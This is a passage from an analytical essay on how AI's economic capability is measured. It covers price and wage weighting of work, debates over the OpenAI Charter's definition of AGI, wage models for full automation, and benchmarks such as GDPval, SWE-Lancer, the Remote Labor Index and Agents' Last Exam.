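|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 33% | 83% |
| New prices | 0.5% | 4.8% |

Economists face the same problem when they measure growth. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) describes GDP as an oddly constructed quantity with no necessary connection to technological capacity. In a comment on the essay, Jess Riedel rejects both mixed measures. If we value today's goods at future prices, the result will be dominated by whichever good has improved least, and if we value future output at today's prices, by whichever has multiplied most. Riedel's example is the transistor, which cost about $1,000 in 1949. Factories now make almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year, so at 1949 prices a year's output would be worth roughly ten billion times world GDP.

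Trammell gives a similar example, in which someone finds a way next year to make caviar very cheaply and builds a car that runs on it. Output valued at this year's prices would grow enormously, but the world would look much the same. A score at old prices avoids these absurd results only if it also uses the old quantities, as the 33% figure does.

The choice of prices also determines how much growth statisticians record, as Coey noted in passing. Suppose that after year one the AI's bookkeeping becomes another hundred times cheaper. People now buy 15,000 units instead of 1,500, and still buy 150 units each of tutoring and haircuts. Valued at the original prices, output rises 8.5-fold, from $1,800 to $15,300. Statisticians who weight each good's growth by its current share of spending would record only about 4.5% growth, because bookkeeping's share was already down to 4.8% and falls to 0.5%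 along the way. The 4.5% figure is closer to what customers gain, since they already had plenty of bookkeeping, while the 8.5-fold figure is closer to the change in the AI.

### Before or after the economy adjusts

Two users of the online forum LessWrong disagreed about which prices suit the definition in OpenAI's Charter. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, pointed out that more than half the people in England used to work in agriculture, but that it would make no sense to say farm machines can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, because those machines clearly don't do half of what the economy produces now. ParrotRobot therefore thought it most natural to count value after the economy has adjusted. By that measure, AI would meet the definition if it could still do more than half of valuable work at the new prices, with more than half of GDP going to AI and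 much less than half to labour.

A user called robo replied that it is more informative to use value as people measure it today. Robo imagined someone in 1800 telephoning 2025 to find out how much mechanised farm equipment will matter to humanity. The caller asks what share of the economy is devoted to it and hears a tiny number, then hears another tiny number for top hats and concludes that neither will be important. Weighting the two by their industries' shares of the 1800 economy would have shown the difference, because farming was a large part of that economy and hat-making was not.

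Robo was particularly worried about a future in which AI could do any remote job almost for free while human manual work was still valuable. The invented economy is like this in year two, when AI does the bookkeeping and tutoring and people cut hair. The system covers 67% of the work at old prices, which meets the Charter's "most", but only 16.7% at new prices, which does not.

ParrotRobot answered that people living in that world wouldn't say AGI had arrived, because they could see that AI couldn't do most of what humans did all day. Ordinary progress would also count as AGI at old prices. If programmers spent 50 years writing separate pieces of software that together took over half of today's tasks, that software would meet the definition even though no one had built a general system.

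This last objection is good, but using new prices is a poor way to address it. A scorer can rule out the 50 years of separate programs by requiring one system to do all the tasks, whereas changing the prices makes the result depend on customers' tastes. ParrotRobot wrote that in a simple model of the economy, counting after adjustment means AI has to do more than half of all tasks. That is right if the elasticity is 1, because each task then keeps its share of spending however cheap it becomes. If there were many equal tasks and AI did each for a cent, it would have to do 91% of them to account for half of all spending at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 1% at an elasticity of 2.

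New prices are the right choice for deciding where the next improvement would do the most good. In another post, ParrotRobot explains that an improvement in one sector raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that sector's current revenue, a result known as Domar aggregation. After year one, making the AI's bookkeeping 1% more productive would raise total output by about 0.05%, but this figure doesn't measure how much the system can already do.

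### Fixing the list at a date

The usual fix, which the Open Philanthropy report adopts, is to take the work that existed on a given date and ask whether AI could do it, regardless of whether anyone uses AI for it. For example, a forecaster might ask when AI could fill 90% of the roles that existed in 2025.

Several forecasts use this approach. In *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, three researchers who study the pace of AI progress, estimated when 99% of "currently fully remote jobs" would be automatable. Their median answers were 13, 4 and 40 years. A commenter asked why Kokotajlo expected a gap of several years between this milestone and a vast increase in the world's energy use. Kokotajlo replied, in the comments on *AI Timelines*, by separating three thresholds that are easy to run together:

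- AI could do 99% of the tasks of 2023 that people can do remotely.
- AI could do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones.
- AI actually does 99% of the tasks of 2023.

Kokotajlo guessed that AI would reach the first two thresholds within the same year, perhaps the same month, but that the third would probably take longer. The date on the list is the same in each case, but only the third threshold depends on firms and customers changing what they do.

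More recent forecasts also distinguish what AI can do from whether people use it. FutureSearch, which tracks how researchers' forecasts change over time, defines AGI as the point when most purely cognitive labour is "automatable" at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to consider three scenarios for AI in 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay adoption. An AI system counted as having a capability only if it was as cheap and reliable as humans are today. In the fastest scenario, AI can surpass all freelance software engineers, customer service agents and paralegals, and can write books that would have been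 good enough for a Pulitzer Prize in 2025.

A fixed list goes out of date as jobs change. A system could pass a test based on a translator's job in 2015 without being able to check machine drafts, which translators are now often paid to do. The list also omits jobs that didn't exist when the scorer wrote it.

Rewriting the list every few years, as statisticians do with the basket of goods they use to measure inflation, keeps it relevant. But if the scorer also updates the weights, prices that AI has already changed come back into the measure. A scorer could avoid this by keeping two results, one for the original list and one for the work that has appeared since.

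### Work that people invent afterwards

Togelius argues that people respond to machines by inventing new valuable work, which is also an objection to fixed lists. Someone a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that many people would become management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers. *Will we ever run out of new jobs* warns against the "lump of labour fallacy", the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Togelius calls the invention of new work the ultimate case of moving goalposts. We can't know which future task will seem to need intelligence, since that depends on what machines have done by then. He concludes that AGI is a useless and even misleading concept.

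Suppose that in year three the hairdressers lose their work to AI and start coaching people in a new hobby, which AI can't do. People want the coaching as much as each of the original tasks, and it costs $1 a unit. The AI still scores 100% on the original list, but its share of spending at new prices is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1), or 23%, and all wages go to coaches. If people invent another task every time AI learns one, AI will never do all the work.

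In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI on real freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues answer this kind of argument with the example of the electronic calculator. It took over the work of people who did sums for a living. They retrained for other jobs, which the calculator couldn't learn because it lacked their general cognitive skills. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs because its developers are trying to automate intelligence itself. A system that could do all current remote work, without having been fitted narrowly to the test, would probably have many of the skills that let people learn new jobs, and could then learn the hobby coaching too.

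This is a strong reply to the claim that no machine could ever keep up, but it depends on the condition about narrow fitting. A long list of jobs is good evidence of general ability only if the system could also have done jobs that aren't on the list. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require working in a team or dealing with a client, as a tutor does, and people displaced from desk work might well move into such jobs. The most direct evidence would come from giving a system and a person work that didn't exist when the system was trained, and comparing how long each took to learn it.

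The reply would also fail if machines could never do some kinds of work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes an influential distinction that Autor and colleagues made in 2003 between routine tasks, which suit machines because they follow explicit rules, and non-routine tasks. Language models now write essays and computer programs without being given explicit rules for doing so. The paper therefore distinguishes instead between work that people can measure and work that they can't, but predicts that AI will keep shifting this boundary by turning more of the world into data. Given these shifts, a list of the jobs that humans will always keep is likely to become outdated at least as quickly as a list of the jobs they have now.

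New goods can also disguise AI's progress when AI makes the new goods. In an example from Trammell, only one good exists at first, and output grows by 2% a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. For 14 years productivity in both grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the second good, until they are buying 66 units of it for each unit of the first. After that, productivity in the first good doubles every year, while productivity in the second stops growing. The price of the first good halves whenever its quantity doubles, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Weighted by spending, the economy now grows by 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5% a year.

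Growth is therefore slower than it was before automation, although machines do everything and are improving extremely fast at part of it. Without the second good, measured growth would have been 100% a year, yet people are much better off with that good. Trammell says this is related to the Baumol effect but distinct from it, because Baumol's slow sector was there from the start. Riedel replies that the slowdown comes from people's tastes, and that the result is much the same if the second good was always available but nobody wanted it yet. In either case, value-weighted growth is a poor guide to what the machines can do. The machines in Trammell's example do 100% of the work, whichever prices are used to weight it, but a scorer who kept the list from before the second good appeared would test them on only 1.5% of what people buy.

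The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey seem to agree that AI's ability and economic growth can diverge. They forecast GDP growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Across the expert groups, disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

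### Wages when AI can do everything

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work. It assumes that each task can be replicated with some amount of computing, possibly a very large amount, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of them or an extreme rise in their price. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples. Other tasks, such as hospitality or the arts, are supplementary. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck tasks, though people can keep working alongside them, and some supplementary work may stay with humans.

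Once this has happened, an hour of someone's work is worth the computing it saves:

wage = A × C

A is the value of the output that one more unit of computing would produce, and C is the number of units needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work the person can do. Suppose a unit of computing is worth $2. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 3 units and an hour of hairdressing takes 20, including the robot, bookkeepers earn $6 an hour and hairdressers earn $40. The time they spent in training doesn't affect their wages. If engineers then find a way to do an hour of hairdressing with 10 units, hairdressers' pay drops to $20 an hour.

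If a scorer used these wages as weights, each task's weight would depend on how much computing AI needs to do it. An hour of hairdressing would count for nearly seven times as much as an hour of bookkeeping because AI needs nearly seven times as much computing to do it. Each time AI improved at a task, that task would count for less. The total score would be no more informative, since the model assumes AI can do everything and the score would always be 100%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues similarly that once AI can reproduce a piece of cognitive work with little human labour, the labour that used to go into it no longer explains its price.

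In year three of the invented economy, AI cuts hair for a cent, so a hairdresser who wants to keep working can charge only a cent. If some keep working at that price, all remaining wages are for work that AI can do, and the score based on those wages jumps from 0% to 100% within a year.

A hairdresser's standard of living rises at first and later falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, we calculate the cost of living by averaging the square roots of the three prices and squaring the result. In year two this is ((0.1 + 0.1 + 1) ÷ 3)², or 0.16, so the $1 wage buys 6.25 times as much as it did at the start.

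| | Hairdresser's wage per unit | Cost of living | What the wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year one | $1 | 0.49 | 2.04 |
| Year two | $1 | 0.16 | 6.25 |
| Year three | $0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Hairdressers prosper in year two because AI has made everything else cheap but can't yet do their job. Once it can, their pay buys only what it did at the start. Restrepo finds the same drop in his model when automation depends on better algorithms. Workers earn a premium while only they can do bottleneck work "that we wished to automate but could not", and they lose it when that work is automated. If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI.

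But labour's share of income goes to zero, because computing grows faster than the population. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for brains, ten billion people would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total. The economy is still far from that limit, since Restrepo puts today's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, a tiny fraction of what eight billion brains perform even at the lower estimate.

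### Whether high pay shows what AI can't do

The hairdressers' good year suggests a different use for wages. If pay for automated work falls to the cost of computing, the work that still pays well may be work AI can't do. High wages would then be a sign of AI's limits, whereas a measure of economic coverage gives AI a higher score when the work it can do pays well.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* supports a version of this idea. In its model, pay for measurable work falls however much training or prestige the work used to require, and premiums move to hard-to-measure work and to people who check AI output or accept liability for it. Restrepo expects computing to be the scarce resource in the end, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts it will be people's capacity to verify what machines have done, and concludes that humans would be missed.

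But a premium for checking isn't evidence that AI can't do the work. The paper describes a zone where firms can automate work cheaply but can't afford to verify it. Suppose AI prepares a company's accounts and an auditor earns a large fee for signing them. The fee may reflect capability, if there are errors that only the auditor can find. It may also reflect permission, if a rule requires somebody to sign or if the fee is for having an auditor the company can sue.

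Restrepo's model gives two more reasons for caution. AI may be able to do a task for years before there is enough computing to make using it worthwhile. Until then people are cheaper, and their pay can rise until it matches the cost of the computing. Good pay for such work therefore shows that computing is scarce, and AI may already be able to do it. Low pay is just as ambiguous, because supplementary work is left to humans when they cost less than the computing needed to replace them.

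Recent wages don't yet follow either prediction. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. They also describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations, relative to others, while wages in those occupations rose. Someone who took high pay as a sign of AI's limits would conclude that AI was bad at these jobs.

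The rise could instead come from a change in who holds them. Suppose a firm employs ten juniors at $50,000 and ten seniors at $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If AI takes over the juniors' tasks and the firm lets them go, average pay rises by a third without anyone getting a raise. It would rise by the same amount if AI could do none of the work and the firm had cut the junior jobs to save money. This is a real possibility, because a Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found similar falls in early-career employment but no strong link between them and firms' use of AI.

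## GDPval: choosing test tasks by total wages

In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for testing and comparing AI systems. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), and OpenAI used GDP and wage figures to choose which occupations to cover. Wages do not affect how much each result counts toward the headline score.

### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Together these sectors produced about 76% of GDP. The team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and calculated the total wages paid in that occupation. They then selected the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages in each sector.

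To decide which occupations were digital, OpenAI had GPT-4o, one of its language models, label each task that O*NET lists as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with each task weighted by its frequency, importance and relevance in O*NET's surveys of workers. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), describes the 60% threshold as a starting point. The list has 44 occupations rather than 45 because retail has only four.

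Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly three-tenths of all US pay based on the total implied by the Iceberg Index. But the $3 trillion includes pay for work that can't be done at a computer. Registered nurses account for $323 billion of it, and GDPval can test a nurse's written care plan but not an injection. If every occupation were exactly at the 60% threshold, and digital and physical tasks paid equally well, the digital work would account for $1.8 trillion.

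Choosing sectors by GDP and then occupations by pay has some odd effects, as five of the nine sectors show.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Yearly pay in the chosen occupations | Share of the $3 trillion | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2% | 11% |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 25% | 11% |
| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | 20% | 11% |
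| Retail | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19% | 9% |
| Information | 5.4% | about $35 billion | 1% | 11% |

Real estate has the largest share of GDP because its output includes rent, even the rent that statisticians estimate homeowners would pay for their own homes. Little of this money goes to employees, so concierges made the list with total pay of $1.8 billion, while an occupation in professional services needed about $109 billion. Most of retail's total comes from general and operations managers, who together earn $477 billion. They work in every sector, but GDPval counts them all in retail.

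Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and each task went through about five rounds of review. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote as a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators compiles a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and calculates its headline scores from these. They cover 14% of the tasks that O*NET lists for the occupations.

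### What the score counts

Experienced people from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work as good as the professional's or better. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as general and operations managers, whose total wages are 265 times larger.

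Weighting the tasks by total wages could give a different score. Real estate and information together have 23% of the tasks but about 3% of the wages. Suppose an AI system matched professionals on 80% of the tasks in those two sectors and 50% elsewhere. It would score 57% by GDPval's method and 51% if each occupation were weighted by its total wages. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models came close to professionals in some occupations and did consistently badly in others, so the choice of weights could matter in practice.

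They do use wages to put a dollar value on each task, by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The values run from $8.53 to about $32,000, with an average of $391. These values don't affect the headline score either, but the same wages go into an estimate of how much money AI could save. An average task in the published set cost $361 to give to a professional, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did it for about 76 cents, or 474 times less. However, someone has to check the result, which took 109 minutes and cost $86. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 39% of the time. If the professional has to redo the task in the other 61% of cases, the expected cost is

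$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The saving shrinks from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. Doubling every wage would hardly change this ratio, because checking the work and doing the task would both cost twice as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of its attempts as bad or worse, including 3% as catastrophic, for example because they recommended fraud or gave a wrong diagnosis. They also thought GPT-5 should have won 23% of these comparisons.

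GDPval scores have risen quickly. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons, against 39% for GPT-5, released a little over a year later. The best model in the original tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the record was 74%, according to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached it with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2, on an extra-high reasoning setting, scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The gap between them is 3 points if ties count and 10 if they don't. Newer models have come out since, so 74% is a minimum for what AI can score today.

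GDPval's tasks leave out parts of these occupations, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work. The prompts contain nearly all the information needed, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out context, such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The tasks also exclude conversations with colleagues or clients and the use of a company's own software. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly, professionals would delegate more of their work to it and check the results, as programmers already do, rather than lose whole jobs to it.

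The score also doesn't measure whether AI systems are allowed to do the work or how widely they are used. Lawyers, pharmacists and nurse practitioners are on the list, and an AI system gets full credit for their tasks whether or not it could legally do them for a client or patient. Patwardhan and colleagues left these factors out deliberately. They argue that adoption figures lag behind what AI can do, since technologies such as electricity took decades to spread, and that testing ability directly gives an earlier warning.

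### Ranking by headcount instead

OpenAI could have chosen the occupations with the most workers instead of those with the highest total wages. To see how much the choice could matter, suppose a sector has four digital occupations and a benchmark has room for two.

| Occupation | Workers | Yearly pay each | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | 1,000 | $40,000 | $40 million |
| Data-entry clerks | 800 | $35,000 | $28 million |
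| Engineers | 500 | $110,000 | $55 million |
| Lawyers | 250 | $170,000 | $42.5 million |

Ranking occupations by headcount selects support agents and clerks, while ranking them by total wages selects engineers and lawyers. An AI system that matches people on 90% of the support and clerical tasks but only 40% of the engineering and legal ones would score 90% on the headcount-based benchmark and 40% on the wage-based one.

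The list can also change when pay does. If lawyers' pay fell by 10%, their wage bill would drop to $38 million and support agents would replace them on the list. The same system would then score 65% instead of 40%. GDPval avoids this for now because it uses wages from May 2024, which are old prices in the previous section's sense. The problem would arise if OpenAI updated the list using wages that AI had already changed.

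In real US data the difference is smaller, but it matters for the definition in OpenAI's Charter. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates that tasks exposed to software built on language models account for 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment. (The introduction gives 51% and 40%.) A system that could do all of this work would do "most" work by pay but not by headcount. By these figures, exposed work pays about 50% more per unit of labour than the rest. Exposure here is an estimate of where AI could help, so the study doesn't show that any system can do the work.

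To get these figures, Bouquet and Sheffi divided each job's pay among its tasks according to how often workers perform them, using O*NET survey answers on about 12,500 tasks. They counted an hourly task as done 2,080 times a year and a daily task as done 260 times. The calculation assumes that all the tasks in a job take equally long each time. If a lawyer checks email hourly and spends one long afternoon a week on a contract, it would therefore assign almost all of the pay for those two tasks to email. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that the method may undercount rare tasks that take a long time.

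### Most benchmarks follow neither pay nor headcount

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the whole US labour market. Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as clicking through a website or editing files. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them near-repeats, so the team took a sample of 10,288 that covered about the same range of work. They used GPT-5 to match each task to the relevant kinds of work and skills in O*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about 90% of them.

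They then compared the number of benchmark tasks in each field with the field's employment and its wage bill, based on median salaries. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, mainly programming, although that field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had very few tasks, even though much of their work is digital.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
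|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The mismatch in skills was similar. Benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers. These skills make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how important each skill is to them. Benchmarks rarely tested interaction with other people, although most jobs involve it.

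Weighting by pay instead of headcount makes benchmarks' neglect of management look worse, because managers earn more than most people. It makes the neglect of personal care look less serious, because that field employs many people at low wages. Computing has a larger share of pay than of jobs, since programmers are well paid, but Wang and colleagues still find that benchmarks emphasize programming far too much. They suggest this is because benchmark builders choose work that, like code, is easy to describe in writing and to check. If so, whether builders weight by pay or by headcount has mattered less in practice than whether they use either measure.

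GDPval does much better on this count. Seven of its 44 occupations are kinds of manager, so management makes up 16% of its tasks rather than 1.4%. Wang and colleagues found that it covered a wider range of fields and skills than almost any other benchmark they studied, though it has only 220 public tasks.

Counting tasks is a crude way to measure what developers are working on, though. The Remote Labor Index contributed nine public projects to the comparison, and WebShop, a test of online shopping, contributed 300 tasks. A Remote Labor Index project takes a person 29 hours on average, so those nine projects could easily represent more work than WebShop's 300 tasks.

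### The economic case for wage weights

The best argument for weighting by pay doesn't depend on the idea that well-paid work is harder. It comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which is the basis of the Domar aggregation that ParrotRobot used. In an efficient economy, a small gain in productivity in one part of the economy raises total output by

growth in output ≈ λ × growth in productivity

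where λ is the value of what that part produces divided by GDP. If the gain is in the productivity of one occupation's workers, λ is their wage bill divided by GDP.

For example, if AI made registered nurses 1% more productive, the gain would be worth about $3.2 billion a year, or 1% of their wage bill. The same improvement for private detectives, who earn $2.4 billion in total, would be worth $24 million. Someone choosing between the two improvements needs to know the wage bills, and headcounts alone would be a poor substitute. This calculation holds even if nurses earn what they do because they are scarce rather than because nursing is hard, as long as their pay equals the value of what an extra hour of nursing produces.

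Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this reasoning to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. The calculation has four inputs:

- About 20% of US work, weighted by pay, is exposed to AI.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years.
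- AI cuts labour costs by about 27% where firms use it. This is the average from two experiments, one on professional writing and the other on customer support.
- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so total costs fall by about 14%.

Multiplying the first two figures, 20% and 23%, gives 4.6% of the economy. Multiplying that by the 14% saving gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy to learn and much of the remaining work is harder.

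This is an estimate of impact, which depends only partly on capability. If firms found it profitable to use AI for 46% of the exposed work instead of 23%, the gain would double without any improvement in the AI. The inputs are also old, since the two experiments tested early language-model assistants that helped people work somewhat faster. Current systems can often complete a task that takes a professional a day. A 27% saving on the labour in a few tasks might be a small enough change for Hulten's theorem to apply, but replacing most of the labour in an occupation would not be.

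### Why the argument fails for large changes

Hulten's theorem treats λ as fixed, but a large gain in productivity changes it. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed that the size of the resulting error depends on how easily people can substitute one thing for another, and on how easily workers and other resources can move. For a simple economy like the three-task one in the previous section, the next term in the approximation is easy to write down:

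growth in output ≈ λa + ½ × λ(1 − λ)(s − 1) × a²

Here a is the growth in productivity, with both growth rates measured in logarithms, and s is the elasticity of substitution. When a is 1%, a² is 0.01%, so the extra term hardly matters. As a grows, the term becomes important, lowering the gain if s is below 1 and raising it if s is above 1.

In the three-task economy, bookkeepers initially earn a third of all wages. Suppose AI makes them more productive, and they move to other work if fewer are needed. The table compares the output growth that Hulten's theorem predicts with the exact result at two elasticities.

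| Bookkeepers' productivity | Hulten's prediction | Exact result, s = 0.5 | Exact result, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Doubles | 26% | 23% | 33% |
| Rises 100-fold | 4.6 times as much output | 2.0 times | 34 times |

We can calculate how much a 1% improvement would raise output from the wage share alone. The effect of a 100-fold improvement also depends on customers' tastes, so output could double or grow 34-fold with the same wage share.

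The error is also large when productivity falls. If bookkeepers became 100 times less productive and s were 0.5, output would fall by 94%, while the theorem predicts a fall of 78%. The economy can therefore depend on work that has a small wage share, such as running a city's water treatment.

Wages are still a good guide to the value of the next small improvement. But Hulten's theorem only calculates what a given improvement is worth, so it can't be used at any scale to determine whether an AI system can do a job.

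### A benchmark that doesn't rank work by pay

In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) call economic output "the metric that ultimately matters", but they explicitly decided against choosing industries "by economic ranking". Instead, they went through all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, kept those with valuable work that people can do at a computer, and grouped them by the kind of work and the software involved.

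This gave 51 fields, from designing proteins to programming factory machines. They then added four emerging fields that the government's 2018 list of occupations doesn't include, using sources such as the research plans of US science agencies. A ranking by total wages could not have selected those four, because official statistics don't record pay for them. Pay is also an especially poor guide to the value of research, since most of the benefit from a discovery goes to people who never pay the researcher.

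By the team's own classification, GDPval covers 16 of the 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Counting fields equally also has a drawback, because the number of fields depends on where the builders draw the boundaries. Splitting animation into two fields would double its weight even if the work stayed the same.

The tasks come from projects that took professionals days or weeks, and computer programs check most of the results. Agents do much worse on them than on GDPval. In the mid-2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in its coding agent Codex, did best, passing 24% of the tasks. It passed 38% in the easiest group and none in the hardest, where no system passed more than one of the 38 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 22% overall.

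GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.2, which won or tied 71% of the time on GDPval, so the model's age can't explain the low score. The projects are longer and often need specialist software, and the standard for passing is stricter. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score and a music file. It exported the music file, but the graders could not confirm that it had produced the printed score or a required screenshot, so they gave it zero. A human grader comparing two imperfect attempts might have given it some credit.

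Sun and colleagues blame AI's limited economic effect largely on benchmarks that leave out real professional work, which they say have led developers to improve AI at the wrong things. Patwardhan and colleagues emphasise how long firms take to adopt any new technology. The low pass rates support Sun and colleagues' view for long projects in specialist software, because firms can't adopt an ability that AI doesn't have. Slow adoption and the cost of checking AI's work are more plausible explanations for the shorter tasks in GDPval, where AI matched or beat professionals most of the time by early 2026.

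## SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index: whether a job's price shows its difficulty

OpenAI estimated GDPval's dollar values from hours and typical wages. SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index instead use jobs from freelance websites, with the prices clients actually paid. Each price shows what one piece of work was worth to one client. Benchmark builders have also treated price as a sign of difficulty, but the results so far suggest that it is a poor guide to which jobs AI can do.

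### Software jobs with a price attached

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in early 2025. It consists of 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork, with real payouts totaling more than $1 million (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). OpenAI treated a job's price as a measure of its difficulty, partly because some clients had raised their offers when nobody solved the job.

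Suppose a client offers $250 to have a bug fixed. Nobody manages it, so the client raises the offer to $500 and then to $1,000, at which point a programmer fixes it. The final price is more informative than the first, which was only the client's guess, because it shows that the programmers who looked at the job couldn't or wouldn't do it for $500.

Difficulty is only one reason programmers may turn down a job at the offered price. The job may be tedious or badly described, or the client may be known for paying late. Competition also affects the price, because a job that three programmers notice may need a higher offer than an equally hard job that a hundred notice. If the first programmer to see a $250 offer accepts it, the price stays at $250 even if the fix takes ten minutes. Within one trade on one website, harder jobs probably pay more on average, but price is only loosely related to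 difficulty.

Using price to measure difficulty for AI also assumes that jobs that are hard for programmers are hard for AI systems. The total amount a system "earns" can't confirm this. Suppose a benchmark has ten jobs at $100 and one at $9,000. A system that completes only the ten $100 jobs earns 10% of the money, and a system that completes only the $9,000 job earns 90%. The second system's larger share doesn't show that it is far more capable, because it may just be good at one kind of job. To test the assumption, we need to know how often systems succeed at each price.

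Some benchmarks use estimated prices rather than prices that anyone paid. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) built its tasks from more than 9,000 data analysis jobs advertised on Freelancer.com. The advertised budgets were often arbitrary guesses, so the study trained a statistical model to predict a "sensible" price from each task's content. The median predicted price is about $250, and the total is about $1.6 million. An AI system's earnings on this benchmark are therefore a forecast of what clients might pay. If the pricing model has learned to associate certain words with higher budgets, the wording of a task's description can raise its price.

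### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including animation, architecture, product design, music, games and data analysis. To build it, Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from elsewhere online, and kept 240. Each project has a written brief, the files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. One client wants five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another wants a bathroom redesign based on a scanned floor plan.

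The freelancers reported how long each project took and what it cost.

| | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 28.9 | 11.5 | 450 |
| Price | $633 | $200 | $22,500 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few projects were very large. Most of the prices are what a client paid, but for some projects the professional estimated a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. Mazeika and colleagues have no price for 5% of the projects and no hours for 16%.

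The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Three people examine each pair of deliverables and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. Individual graders agreed 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also add up the prices of the projects an AI system completes and call the total "dollars earned". A system that completed every project would earn $143,991.

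The selection of projects affects both measures. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require working with clients or in a team, and projects whose results take time to judge. They also left out Upwork's content writing category, because AI could already do many of those projects and including them "would not provide much information". Excluding writing makes sense for a test that has to distinguish between new systems, but it lowers the score as a measure of how much remote work AI can do. It is also a small example of the circularity that critics complain about, since the test excludes writing because AI is good at it.

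### Counting projects and counting dollars

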